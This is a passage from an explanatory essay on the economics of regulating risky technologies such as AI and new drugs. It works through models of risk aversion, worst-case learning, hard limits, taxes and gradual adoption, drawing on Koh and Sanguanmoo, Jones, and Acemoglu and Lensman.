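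In the example, a technology at level l is worth +l to both the firm and the regulator if it is safe and −l if it is dangerous. Both have constant absolute risk aversion, so the amount each would give up to avoid a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has. The firm's utility from an outcome worth w is −e^(−aw) and the regulator's is −e^(−rw), where a and r measure their risk aversion and r is larger than a. Utility at level zero is −1 here instead of 0, but this doesn't affect their choices.

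Suppose the firm's risk aversion a is 0.5, and the regulator's risk aversion r is either 0.8 (milder) or 1.2 (stricter). The firm would pay up to 0.24 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses 1, the milder regulator up to 0.36, and the stricter one up to 0.49. Only the stricter regulator is more than twice as risk-averse as the firm, though the two regulators don't seem far apart.

### Where each side stops

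If the firm's belief stays at μ, its expected utility at level l is

U(μ, l) = −μ · e^(−al) − (1 − μ) · e^(al).

A small further step raises the first term at a rate of a · μ · e^(−al) and lowers the second at a rate of a · (1 − μ) · e^(al). The firm stops when these rates are equal, which happens when the odds of safety, μ/(1 − μ), equal e^(2al). Its preferred level is therefore

l = ln(odds of safety) / (2a),

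and the regulator's is the same with r in place of a. The 2 appears because risk aversion affects both outcomes. As the level rises, each further gain is worth less to the firm and each further loss costs it more, and the odds have to make up for both.

| Belief that the technology is safe | Firm stops at (a = 0.5) | Milder regulator stops at (r = 0.8) | Stricter regulator stops at (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
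| 75% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The firm always goes 2.4 times as far as the stricter regulator would, so the gap between them grows as both become more optimistic about the technology's safety. The gap is 0.6 levels when both think the technology is 75 percent likely to be safe, and 4 levels when both think it is 99.9 percent likely.

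### Small probabilities and large losses

Under the worst-case learning process from the previous section, a firm without bad news is barely willing to continue. At level l, its odds of safety are then exactly e^(2al), so its odds of danger are e^(−2al), and once these are small they are almost the same as the probability of danger. Meanwhile, a dangerous technology at level l costs the regulator e^(rl). The probability times the loss is roughly

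e^(−2al) · e^(rl) = e^((r − 2a)l),

which shrinks as the level rises if r is below 2a and grows if r is above it.

| Level | Chance of danger for a firm without bad news | Milder regulator's loss | Chance times loss | Stricter regulator's loss | Chance times loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 55 | 0.37 | 403 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 2,980 | 0.14 | 163,000 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 8.9 million | 0.02 | 26 billion | 55 |

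By level 10, the firm has good reason to be almost certain that its technology is safe. As the remaining danger becomes less likely, it matters less and less to the milder regulator but becomes more important to the stricter one.

The total expected loss also includes losses from dangerous technologies that stopped at lower levels. Including them doesn't move the dividing line. If r is exactly 2a, the total also grows without limit, but only in proportion to the maximum level. Because these totals are in units of utility, which are hard to interpret, the next table converts them into the sure loss that the regulator would find equally bad, using a starting belief of 0.9.

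| Maximum level | Milder regulator | Stricter regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| No maximum | 1.3 | No limit |

The stricter regulator's expected utility falls exponentially, but the equivalent sure loss rises by only about one sixth of a unit for each further level. The loss is therefore unbounded, but it grows gradually. The milder regulator has reason to be unhappy too. It would rather ban the technology than accept a sure loss of 1.3, although it would gladly have let the firm proceed if the firm had learned nothing and stopped at level 2.2.

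The statement of this example in the 2024 paper has the 2 on the wrong side of the inequality. It gives the condition for an unbounded loss as 2r > a, which would include every regulator at least as risk-averse as the firm. The correct condition, r > 2a, appears in the explanation that follows and in the appendix calculation.

A regulator can use the condition only if it knows the firm's attitude to risk. In the revised version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the adversary choose the firm's preferences as well as what it learns. Without a hard limit, the worst case is then unbounded whenever the loss from a dangerous technology eventually becomes far larger than the gain from a safe one. In the example, even the milder regulator would face an unbounded worst case, because the firm's a might be 0.3.

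### When the harm is larger than the gain

The example treats gains and losses symmetrically, which seems generous for a technology that could cause a pandemic. Suppose instead that each level still gains 1 if the technology is safe but costs k if it is dangerous. The 2024 paper doesn't work out this case, but the same steps apply. The firm now continues only if its odds of safety are at least

k · e^(a(1 + k)l),

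while the regulator's loss is e^(rkl). The expected loss therefore has no limit if rk is at least a(1 + k), or

r/a ≥ 1 + 1/k.

| Cost of danger per level (k) | Critical ratio r/a | Critical r if a = 0.5 | What that regulator would pay to avoid the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.505 | 0.24 |

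The firm would pay 0.24 to avoid the coin toss. When the loss from danger is ten times the gain from safety (k = 10), the worst case has no limit once the regulator would pay 0.26 to avoid it. At k = 100, the two amounts are the same to two decimal places.

The firm requires better odds partly because the possible loss is growing and partly because further gains are worth less to it. The second reason partly protects the regulator, since it makes the firm more cautious without increasing the regulator's loss. When k is 1, the two reasons contribute equally, and the protection is enough for a regulator up to twice as risk-averse as the firm. When k is 10, the firm's caution comes almost entirely from the possible loss, and a regulator slightly more risk-averse than the firm soon finds that caution inadequate.

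Larger harms make the firm stop much earlier if it learns nothing. At odds of 999 to 1, it would stop at level 6.9 if k is 1 but at 0.8 if k is 10. The worst-case process overcomes this caution by giving the firm more bad news.

### News at a constant rate

In the original example, where k equals 1, bad news in the worst-case process arrives at a constant rate of 2a per level once it begins, because the number of dangerous technologies without bad news falls in proportion to e^(−2al). An ordinary danger might also reveal itself at a constant rate h, starting from level zero, but there would be no reason for h to depend on the firm's risk aversion.

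Silence up to level l multiplies the firm's odds of safety by e^(hl), while the odds it requires are e^(2al). If h is less than 2a, the requirement eventually overtakes the firm's confidence, and it stops of its own accord at

l = ln(starting odds) / (2a − h).

If h is at least 2a, a firm that starts with better than even odds never stops without bad news. The chance that a dangerous technology remains undetected falls like e^(−hl), so the regulator's total expected loss is finite if h exceeds r. The results below use a = 0.5, the stricter regulator, a starting belief of 0.9 and no maximum level.

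| Rate of bad news (h) | Firm without bad news | Sure outcome the regulator would find equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops at level 2.2 | Loss of 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Stops at level 4.4 | Loss of 1.1 |
| 0.9 | Stops at level 22 | Loss of 4.7 |
| 1.1 | Never stops | Unlimited loss |
| 1.5 | Never stops | Gain of 0.6 |

The loss is unlimited only when the rate is between 1.0 and 1.2, and a real danger would fall in this narrow range only by coincidence. But a rate of 0.9, outside the range, still leaves the regulator much worse off than if the firm had learned nothing. The range also widens with the size of the harm. For k = 10 and the same a and r, it runs from 5.5 to 12, if the firm is confident enough to start.

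Because r is below 2a, any rate high enough to keep the firm going indefinitely also keeps the milder regulator's expected loss finite.

### How far would the technology have to go?

The revised version replaces the example with one about consumption. It follows the economist Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in assuming that both sides have constant relative risk aversion. This means that people would give up the same percentage of their consumption to avoid a gamble between given percentage changes, however much they consume. A coefficient γ measures their risk aversion. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling is worth the same. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

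Consumption grows exponentially with the level if the technology is safe and shrinks exponentially if it is dangerous. The mathematics is then the same as before, with γ − 1 in the place of a or r. If k is again the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, the condition that Koh and Sanguanmoo give for an unbounded loss is

(regulator's γ − 1) / (firm's γ − 1) > 1 + 1/k.

Koh and Sanguanmoo give an example with equal rates of gain and loss, which make the critical ratio 2, and a regulator whose γ is 2. If the firm's γ is 1.6, the ratio is 1.67 and the regulator's utility levels off near −3. If the firm's γ is 1.4, the ratio is 2.5 and the regulator's utility falls without limit. They conclude that even small differences in risk attitudes can lead to vastly different outcomes in this worst case.

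The difference between the two firms is small. The first firm would swap a coin toss between doubling and halving its consumption for a sure 87 percent of what it has now, and the second for a sure 91 percent. The regulator would accept 80 percent. Even smaller differences are enough near log utility because the condition uses γ − 1. A firm with a γ of 1.05 would be at the critical ratio with a regulator whose γ is 1.1.

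However, each level multiplies or divides consumption by about 2.7, so the technology has to transform the economy before the difference between the two firms becomes large. The table assumes that the technology is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, which makes the limit exactly −3. The last two columns show the share of present consumption that, if received for certain, the regulator would consider as good as the worst case.

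| Maximum level | Consumption multiplied or divided by up to | If the firm's γ is 1.6 | If the firm's γ is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 72% | 56% |
| 5 | 148 | 48% | 21% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 38% | 6% |
| No maximum | No limit | 33% | 0% |

For comparison, real income per person in the United States doubled over the past 40 years, according to an article from Stanford GSB, Jones's business school. A maximum level of 1 is already a larger change than that. At that level, the worst case is bad with either firm and somewhat worse with the less cautious one, and nothing special happens at the critical ratio. The sharp distinction between a limited and an unlimited loss matters only for a technology that could make people hundreds of times richer or poorer.

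It also requires that losses have no upper limit. As consumption approaches zero, the regulator's utility falls without limit. If utility had a floor, the expected loss could never exceed the loss at that floor. Suppose the stricter regulator in the first example thought nothing could be worse than a dangerous technology at level 10. With the same pattern of bad news, its expected loss would be about the same as if the technology had a maximum level of 10, equivalent to a sure loss of 2.9. That is still large, since the regulator could have had zero loss by banning the technology. There is therefore reason for concern even if losses are bounded, although the exact critical ratio depends on their being unbounded.

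### What a single planner would accept

In Jones's own model, a single planner decides how long to use AI. Each further year of use raises consumption but also raises the risk that AI kills everybody. According to the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's (2023) notes on a talk by Jones, the planner maximizes the probability of survival multiplied by the utility from consumption. The model has no learning and no conflict between a firm and a regulator.

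Jones finds that with log utility (γ = 1), the gains from AI can be worth a one-in-three chance of human extinction. When γ is 2 or more, the acceptable risk in his models is much lower.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI then offers 10 percent more consumption for a 1 percent risk of losing everything. The planner should accept this until the value of a year of life reaches ten times a year's consumption.

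With log utility, the value of a year of life relative to consumption rises by only 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so it takes four such increases to get from six to ten, where the planner stops. By then, 40 years have passed, people are 55 times richer, and they have faced a 33 percent chance of not surviving. With a γ of 2, the value of extra consumption falls much faster, and the planner stops when people are only 57 percent richer.

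| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.4 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 9% |
| 1.6 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

The first row reproduces Jones's one-in-three chance, and the others apply the same calculation to different values of γ. A firm with log utility and a regulator with a γ of 2 would disagree by a factor of more than seven about how much extinction risk to accept, even if they had the same evidence and the firm bore its full share of the harm.

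The planner's choice changes much less between γ = 1.4 and γ = 1.6, the values that separate an unlimited loss from a limited one in Koh and Sanguanmoo's example. In Jones's model, the worst outcome is extinction, which reduces utility to zero but no lower, so the answer depends mainly on how much people value becoming very rich. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the gains from a safe technology are limited when γ is above 1, while the losses from a dangerous one are unlimited.

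Jones finds that his results extend even to what he calls singularity scenarios, where growth becomes explosive, because when utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption has a finite value. With the numbers above and a γ of 2, a planner offered infinite consumption in a single gamble would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. With a γ of 3, the limit would be 1 in 13. A planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

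Jones doesn't claim to have found the right amount of risk, because it depends on parameters that nobody can measure precisely. A regulator would have the same problem working out whether a firm is more or less than half as risk-averse as itself, because it would need to know both its own and the firm's attitudes to outcomes that no society has experienced.

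## Which rules limit the damage when the regulator cannot see what the firm has learned?

A regulator can tax a firm and cap its activity without knowing what the firm has learned or how much risk the firm will accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a hard cap, which applies whatever the firm believes, gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. Taxes can also restrain the firm, but their effect depends on the firm's belief, which the regulator cannot see.

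### Taxes and limits under worst-case learning

In the earlier example, the firm gains 1 per level if the technology is safe and loses 9 per level if it is dangerous. The regulator also counts a harm of 0.05 times the level squared if it is dangerous. With a starting belief of 0.91 that the technology is safe, the regulator would stop near level 11, but the firm would never stop.

The regulator could do nothing, charge a proportional tax of 0.4 per level, charge a steeply rising tax of 0.0045 times the level squared, or impose a hard limit at level 11. The steeply rising tax equals the extra harm the regulator expects at a belief of 0.91. Unlike liability, none of these rules depends on whether the technology turns out to be dangerous.

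The table shows how confident the firm must be to go past each level if it expects to learn nothing more.

| Level | No rule | Proportional tax | Steep tax | Hard limit at 11 | Belief the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 94% | 90.5% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 90% | 94% | 94.5% | Not allowed | 93.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 94% | 99% | Not allowed | 95% |
| 200 | 90% | 94% | Stops even at 100% | Not allowed | 96.7% |

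The proportional tax lowers the firm's expected gain from each level from 10μ − 9 to 10μ − 9.4, which raises the belief the firm needs from 90 to 94 percent at every level. The belief the regulator requires rises with the level, so the tax is too strict at level 50 and too lenient at level 100.

A firm that is 91 percent sure its technology is safe would not start under this tax, but it might after learning more. Suppose there are 1,000 such firms, 910 with safe technologies and 90 with dangerous ones. The adversary from the worst-case theorem, who chooses what the firms learn, gives 32 of the 90 proof that their technologies are dangerous. The other 968 firms are now 910/968, or 94 percent, sure of safety, and they all go to the maximum level, including the 58 with dangerous technologies. A higher tax makes the adversary reveal more of the dangerous technologies, but the firms with the remaining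 ones still go to the maximum.

| Maximum level | No rule | Tax of 0.4 | Tax of 0.8 | Hard limit at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −35 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 200 | −160 | −39 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 400 | −680 | −310 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | −4,400 | −2,517 | −186 | 0.6 |

These are the regulator's expected payoffs under the worst learning process for each rule. Where the payoff is zero, the worst process reveals nothing to the firms, so they stay out. With a tax of 0.4, the worst-case payoff becomes negative once the technology can go past level 133. Doubling the tax raises that threshold to level 800. A tax of 1 or more would prevent a negative worst case, but only because no firm would then have a reason to start.

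The steep tax works better because the belief in safety that the firm needs to continue eventually rises faster than the belief the regulator would require. Even a firm that is certain of safety stops at level 111, because the tax on another level would exceed the gain. The tax also stops some firms earlier than the regulator would like. A firm that is 95 percent sure of safety stops at level 56, while the regulator, with the same belief, would continue to level 100. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe the hard limit as the extreme case of such a tax, with no charge up to a certain level and a prohibitive charge after it.

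The regulator also has to know the firm's payoffs to design a steep tax. If the firm gained 2 per level from a safe technology instead of 1, the same tax would let it go as far as level 222. The hard limit would stay at level 11 because it depends only on the regulator's payoffs and belief.

Koh and Sanguanmoo offer guidance for choosing the least bad of the available rules when a hard limit is politically impossible. They prove that if the firm behaves as if it were more risk-averse under one rule than under another, the first rule's worst case is at least as good for the regulator as the second's.

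### The best guarantee

A rule is robust if it gives the regulator the best guaranteed result over all the learning processes the firm might have. The main theorem is that one robust rule combines a fixed charge for entry, no further charge up to a certain level, and a hard limit at that level. The regulator sets the limit using only its starting belief, p.

In the 2024 version of the paper, the regulator values the money it collects. The formulas are

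limit = the level l that maximizes [U(p, l) − U(p, 0)] + V(p, l),

entry charge = U(p, limit) − U(p, 0).

The part in brackets is what the firm expects to gain from entering if it never learns anything. The entry charge takes all of this gain, so a firm that never learns is just willing to enter. The firm will also enter under any other learning process, because it can always ignore what it learns.

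In the revised version, the regulator cares only about what the technology does. It drops the entry charge and sets the limit at the level that maximizes V(p, l), which is its static choice. If the regulator also wants revenue, it brings back an entry charge and sets a limit that gives some weight to the firm's payoff.

The proof for the version without revenue has four steps.

1. No rule can guarantee more than V(p, limit). The adversary can always choose to tell the firm nothing. The firm then decides with the same belief as the regulator, and no rule can lead it to a better level than the one the regulator would choose for itself.

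2. The hard limit achieves this payoff if the firm learns nothing. The firm would like to go at least as far as the regulator, so it enters and continues until the limit stops it.

3. If the firm does learn something, the regulator does at least as well. Some firms still go to the limit, and the others stop earlier. Those that stop earlier do so voluntarily, and the regulator would rather have them stop there than go on to the limit.

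4. The guarantee in step 3 therefore equals the upper bound in step 1, and no other rule can have a better one.

In step 3, write μ for the firm's belief when it stops and s for the level where it stops. The argument is then

average of V(μ, s) ≥ average of V(μ, limit) = V(p, limit).

The inequality holds because the regulator agrees with every early stop. The equality holds because the regulator's payoff at a fixed level is linear in the belief, and the firm's possible beliefs average to p.

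The regulator agrees with early stops because it is at least as averse to risk as the firm. Going further widens the range of possible outcomes, since it raises the payoff if the technology is safe and lowers the payoff if the technology is dangerous.

This argument holds only if the firm faces no charge for continuing. Suppose the regulator in the first drug example limited the company to 1,000 patients but also charged it 5 for going past 100. With a belief of 80 percent, the company would expect to gain only 4.4 from going past 100, which is less than the charge, so it would stop. The regulator would get 6.0 instead of 8.4. It also could no longer infer anything about the drug from the company's early stop, because the charge might have caused it.

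### What the limit is worth

The earlier example with constant absolute risk aversion shows how much a limit can matter. The firm's risk aversion is 0.5, the stricter regulator's is 1.2, and the starting belief is 0.99. Without revenue, the regulator's limit is about 1.9, while the firm would go to about 4.6.

With the limit and no learning, the regulator's expected utility is

−0.99 · e^(−1.2 · 1.9) − 0.01 · e^(1.2 · 1.9) ≈ −0.20.

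A ban would give the regulator a utility of −1, the value at level zero, and no rule would give about −2.5. The regulator would therefore rather ban a technology that is 99 percent likely to be safe than let this firm decide how far to develop it. With the limit, the regulator much prefers development to a ban.

The table adds two other learning processes, with a maximum level of 10. The bracketed amounts are the sure gains or losses the regulator would find equally good.

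| What the firm learns | With a limit at 1.9 | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.20 (gain of 1.3) | −2.5 (loss of 0.8) |
| Bad news at the worst-case rate | −0.20 (gain of 1.3) | −31 (loss of 2.9) |
| The truth, before it starts | −0.11 (gain of 1.8) | −0.01 (gain of 3.8) |

The learning process that is worst for the regulator when the firm faces no limit does no harm when there is a limit, because the bad news starts only at level 4.6. But if the firm knows from the beginning whether the technology is safe, the limit does harm, because the firm never starts dangerous technologies and the limit only holds back safe ones.

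If the regulator valued revenue as in the 2024 formulas, it would raise the limit to about 2.4 and charge the firm an entry fee of 0.66, in units of the firm's utility. The limit would be higher because the regulator would collect part of what the firm gains by going further.

### Why not reward the firm for going further?

Many other rules have the same guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that, when the regulator also doesn't know the firm's preferences, a rule is robust exactly when it imposes the hard limit and never charges the firm more for reaching the limit than for stopping earlier. Such a rule can subsidize the firm for continuing to the limit.

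Such a subsidy doesn't change the guarantee, but it does worse than the plain limit in other cases. Suppose the drug company faces a limit of 1,000 patients. After 100 patients, it will receive evidence that has a 0.25 probability of lowering its belief from 80 to 50 percent and a 0.75 probability of raising it to 90 percent. Under the plain limit, the company stops at 100 patients if the evidence is bad and continues to 1,000 if it is good. The regulator's expected payoff is 0.25 · 0 + 0.75 · 13.2 = 9.9.

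With a subsidy of 5 for reaching 1,000 patients, the company continues even at a belief of 50 percent, because the subsidy exceeds the loss of 1 it expects from the step itself. The evidence no longer affects what the company does, and the regulator's expected payoff falls to 8.4, the same as if the company had learned nothing.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the plain limit does at least as well as any other robust rule whatever the firm learns and prefers, and better in some cases. The proof covers only rules that don't alternate repeatedly between rewarding and penalizing further development. They also prove that no rule of any kind does at least as well as the plain limit in every case and better in some. A rule with a worse guarantee, such as a tax or no rule at all, might still do better if the firm happened to learn well.

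The same guarantee holds in versions of the model where the firm chooses what to learn and pays for it, even if the regulator doesn't know the cost. It also holds if the firm mispredicts its future learning. If a breakthrough could make a dangerous technology safe, the regulator should become more optimistic over time, even without evidence, and raise the limit accordingly.

### Limits that move with the regulator's own evidence

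A limit based on the starting belief makes sense only while the regulator learns nothing. If the regulator gathers its own evidence, it should use an adaptive limit, which rises when that evidence is favourable and falls when it is not. The limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. This may be a little further than its present belief justifies, because it expects to learn something at the next level.

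Suppose the regulator in the last example can run a test at level 1 that never gives a false alarm and catches 90 percent of dangerous technologies. After a clean result, the odds of safety rise from 99:1 to 990:1, and the regulator raises the limit from 1.9 to 2.9. After an alarm, it stops the technology at level 1. Its guaranteed utility improves from −0.20 to −0.09, equivalent to raising a sure gain from 1.3 to 2.0. This guarantee doesn't depend on how much more the firm knows than the test reveals.

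The proof is almost the same as before. The adversary can tell the firm nothing beyond what the regulator knows, so no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve alone. Under the adaptive limit, anything more the firm learns can only help.

The regulator should adjust the limit only in response to its own evidence, and should not raise it because the firm says it has become more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider rules under which the firm reports its belief and the regulator adjusts later charges in response. These rules don't improve the guarantee, because in the worst case the firm has nothing to report that the regulator doesn't already know. Data that the regulator can check do count, since they become part of its own evidence.

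When evidence also arrives as time passes, Koh and Sanguanmoo replace the cap on the level with a speed limit, which caps how much the level may rise in each period.

### Would the regulator keep to the rule?

A rule works only if firms expect the regulator to follow it. In the drug example, once the company has treated 100 patients, the regulator would do better to cancel the subsidy, so that the company stops if it has received bad evidence. If the company expects the cancellation, the subsidy gives it no reason to continue.

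Under the plain limit, the regulator has no such temptation. If the firm stops early, the regulator can infer that it would want to stop too, so it has no reason to offer better terms, and firms gain nothing by pretending to lose interest. If the firm continues below the limit, the regulator still knows little about what the firm has learned. If the firm reaches the limit, it may be only weakly optimistic, which is a reason to keep the limit.

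Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the adaptive limit doesn't require the regulator to bind itself in advance. They prove that it is the only robust rule with this property when the technology has a finite number of levels.

Their test is rather weak, as they acknowledge. It requires only that, at each point, no new rule would be at least as good as the existing one in every possible case and better in some. A regulator with a definite opinion about what the firm has probably learned, or one under pressure from the industry, might still want to raise the limit once the firm reached it. The theorem gives the regulator a good argument for refusing, but it doesn't show that a real regulator would refuse.

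### Is the hard limit too strict?

A hard limit also stops technologies that both the firm and the regulator would want to continue. If the limit is 1,000 patients, a drug company that is 95 percent sure its drug is safe has to stop there, just like one that is only 75 percent sure. The regulator would want the more confident company to go on to 10,000 patients if it could tell the two apart.

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that a regulator can't lose much by using the robust rule, an adaptive limit. If the regulator learns quickly, the limit soon rises for safe technologies, and even the best rule can't improve on it by much. This is convincing for drug trials, where regulators can see much of the evidence. If the regulator learns slowly, they argue, rules without a limit can lead to unbounded losses under plausible learning processes. They also show that a regulator who averages over a wide enough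 range of possible learning processes and firm preferences, instead of planning for the worst case, should still impose a finite limit. They infer that the regulator can't lose much by using the robust rule in this case either.

The second reply is a stronger argument for having a limit than for setting it where the theorem does. In the example with a starting belief of 0.99, suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the firm will know the truth before it starts and a 10 percent chance that it will learn nothing. The best hard limit is then about 2.9, which gives the regulator −0.07. The robust limit of 1.9 is too strict for this regulator, but it gives −0.12, which is still better than the −0.26 from having no limit. The regulator would prefer no limit to one at 1.9 only if it were more than 96 percent sure that the firm would know the truth.

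The drug example gives a different answer because the possible harm is smaller and not catastrophic, which makes planning for the worst case harder to justify. If the company learned the truth after 100 patients, a limit of 1,000 patients would lower the regulator's expected payoff from 17.2 to 12.4. If the company learned nothing, the limit would raise it from 7.2 to 8.4. The regulator should therefore prefer no limit if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the company will learn the truth in time.

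Koh and Sanguanmoo defend robustness as a guide to policy for risky technologies because the worst case is plausible and very bad, though they say robustness is often a poor guide. They add that the alternative is hard to calculate. If the regulator learns nothing but knows exactly how the firm learns, the best rule can be a tax that varies with the level, but only under further technical conditions. The right tax is also sensitive to the details of the firm's learning.

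Another criticism is that a good worst-case guarantee doesn't show how well a rule does in other cases. As Koh and Sanguanmoo note, Tilman Börgers argued in 2017 that a rule can have the best guarantee and still be dominated by another rule. They respond by comparing their rule with other robust rules.

The regulator in the theorem assumes nothing about how the firm learns, but it trusts its own starting belief completely. If the true chance of safety were 90 percent instead of 99, the limit at 1.9 would give the regulator −1.09, slightly worse than a ban. Experts who disagree about the risks of a technology will also disagree about where the limit should be, and the theorem cannot settle that disagreement. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results concern the form of the rule rather than the exact level, and that actual limits may well be too strict or too lax.

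### Prices against quantities

Economists have long debated whether a regulator should set a price and let firms choose how much to do, or set the quantity directly. In Weitzman's 1974 comparison, a firm knows its own costs better than the regulator does. A price lets the firm use this knowledge, but the firm may respond too strongly. If the regulator fixes the quantity instead, it can be sure of the result but makes no use of what the firm knows.

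In Weitzman's standard case, the marginal benefit and marginal cost curves are straight lines. Write b for the steepness of the marginal benefit curve, c for the steepness of the marginal cost curve, and σ² for the variance of the shifts in marginal cost that only the firm sees. The advantage of a price over a quantity is

σ² · (c − b) / (2c²).

A price is better than a quantity if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller. When c is small, firms respond strongly to small differences between the price and their costs, so a small error in the price causes a large error in the quantity.

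The firm with proportional gains and losses is an extreme version of this. It expects the same gain from each additional level, so a small change in its belief can move it from zero to the maximum. The harm to society grows faster and faster as the level rises. Both features also favour a quantity limit in Weitzman's analysis. But Weitzman's regulator knows how likely the different costs are, and his firm's private knowledge is about its own costs. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator has no such probabilities, and the firm's private knowledge is about harm to everybody.

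A fee does better than a fixed limit if the regulator knows the firm's preferences. In the drug example, the regulator could charge the company 2.5 to go past 1,000 patients. At a belief of μ, the company expects to gain 21μ − 15 from going on to 10,000 patients, so it pays the fee only if its belief is at least 83 percent, which is the threshold the regulator requires. The fee keeps the guarantee of 8.4 and lets the more confident companies continue.

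But suppose the company bears only a quarter of the harm instead of half, and the regulator doesn't know this. The company now pays the fee at any belief above 74 percent. At 80 percent, it goes on to 10,000 patients, and the regulator gets 7.2. Koh and Sanguanmoo say a hard limit is needed mainly because of what the firm might learn, but in this example the regulator needs one only because it is also unsure of the firm's preferences. Their proof that every robust rule must include the limit lets the adversary choose both what the firm learns and what it prefers.

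Guo and Shmaya, in *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2025), use a different test for a regulator that doesn't know a monopoly's costs or the demand for its product. Their regulator minimizes its largest possible regret, which is the gap between what it gets and what it could have got with full information. Regret counts missed benefits as well as harm, which answers part of the complaint that worst-case planning is too cautious. If the regulator cares only about consumers, the best rule is a price cap. If it counts the firm's profit equally, it should subsidize each unit sold to encourage production, but cap the total subsidy so that the firm doesn't produce far too much.

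## Should the regulator limit how far a technology goes or how fast it grows?

A hard limit lets the firm reach the permitted level as quickly as it likes, while a speed limit spreads the rise over several periods. The slower rise postpones the benefits if the technology is safe, so the regulator needs a reason to wait, usually that it expects to know more later.

Whether the regulator will know more depends on where the knowledge comes from. Suppose the drug company has treated 100 patients, and the drug may cause a disease that laboratory animals would develop within a year. If the regulator holds the company at 100 patients for that year, it can learn from the animals whether the drug causes the disease while only 100 people have taken it. But if the drug harms one patient in 5,000 and has no effect on animals, treating 100 patients has only a 2 percent chance of revealing the harm, and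 another ten years at 100 patients would add nothing.

### When time alone teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks simply because time passes. In its model, each of many sectors can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous use. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, and everybody sees it. Some of the sectors using the technology at that moment cannot switch back, and they suffer damage that grows with its capabilities. One of the paper's examples is schools that cannot stop using language models even after it becomes clear that these harm learning.

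In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever come is 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come falls to 8 percent. The formula is the same as for a firm that hears no bad news, with years in place of levels.

A disaster does no harm to a sector that has not yet adopted the technology. Each sector should therefore wait until the gain from using the technology this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster this year. Write N and O for the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, d for the yearly damage as a multiple of N, r for the discount rate, and g for the growth rate of each technology. The sector should adopt when

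N − O > c · [O / (r − g_O) + (d − 1) · N / (r − g_N)],

where c is the chance this year of a disaster that the sector cannot escape. The bracket adds up the old output that the sector would lose forever and the damage, net of new output, that it would suffer forever.

Suppose that in a sector where the damage would be three times the output, the old technology would produce 100 a year after 30 years and the new one 120. Switching would then gain 20 a year. The chance of an inescapable disaster is 0.13 percent a year and the loss would be about 22,100, so the expected loss is 29 a year. This is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. Five years later, the gain and the expected loss are both about 23.5, and the sector should switch.

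Sectors with less to lose should switch sooner, so the best adoption is gradual. The table applies the formula to the two growth rates in the example, 2.6 and 3.8 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old technology. It shows the share of sectors using the new technology if no disaster has happened. In the columns for firms, each firm counts only the square root of the damage multiple, so it treats damage of four times its output as twice its output.

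| Year | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Best adoption, slower growth | Adoption by firms, slower growth | Best adoption, faster growth | Adoption by firms, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0% | Under 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

After the first decades, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly than the slower-growing one. In year 35, the sector in the example would gain 88 a year from the faster-growing technology instead of 23, but an inescapable disaster would do 193,000 in damage instead of 22,600. The damage grows as fast as the technology does and lasts forever. This result holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that in sectors with smaller damage, faster growth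 should speed up adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

Waiting sacrifices little of the technology's benefit in this model. If the technology is safe, the best path gives up about 11 percent of what the slower-growing version could have added to discounted output, and about 3 percent of what the faster-growing version could have added. The second figure is so low because the 4 percent discount rate is barely above the 3.8 percent growth rate. More than half of the discounted value of the technology's output then arrives over 300 years from now, so a delay of a few decades reduces that value very little. With a higher discount rate, the same delay would sacrifice a larger share of the benefits.

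### Why firms adopt too early, and which rules help

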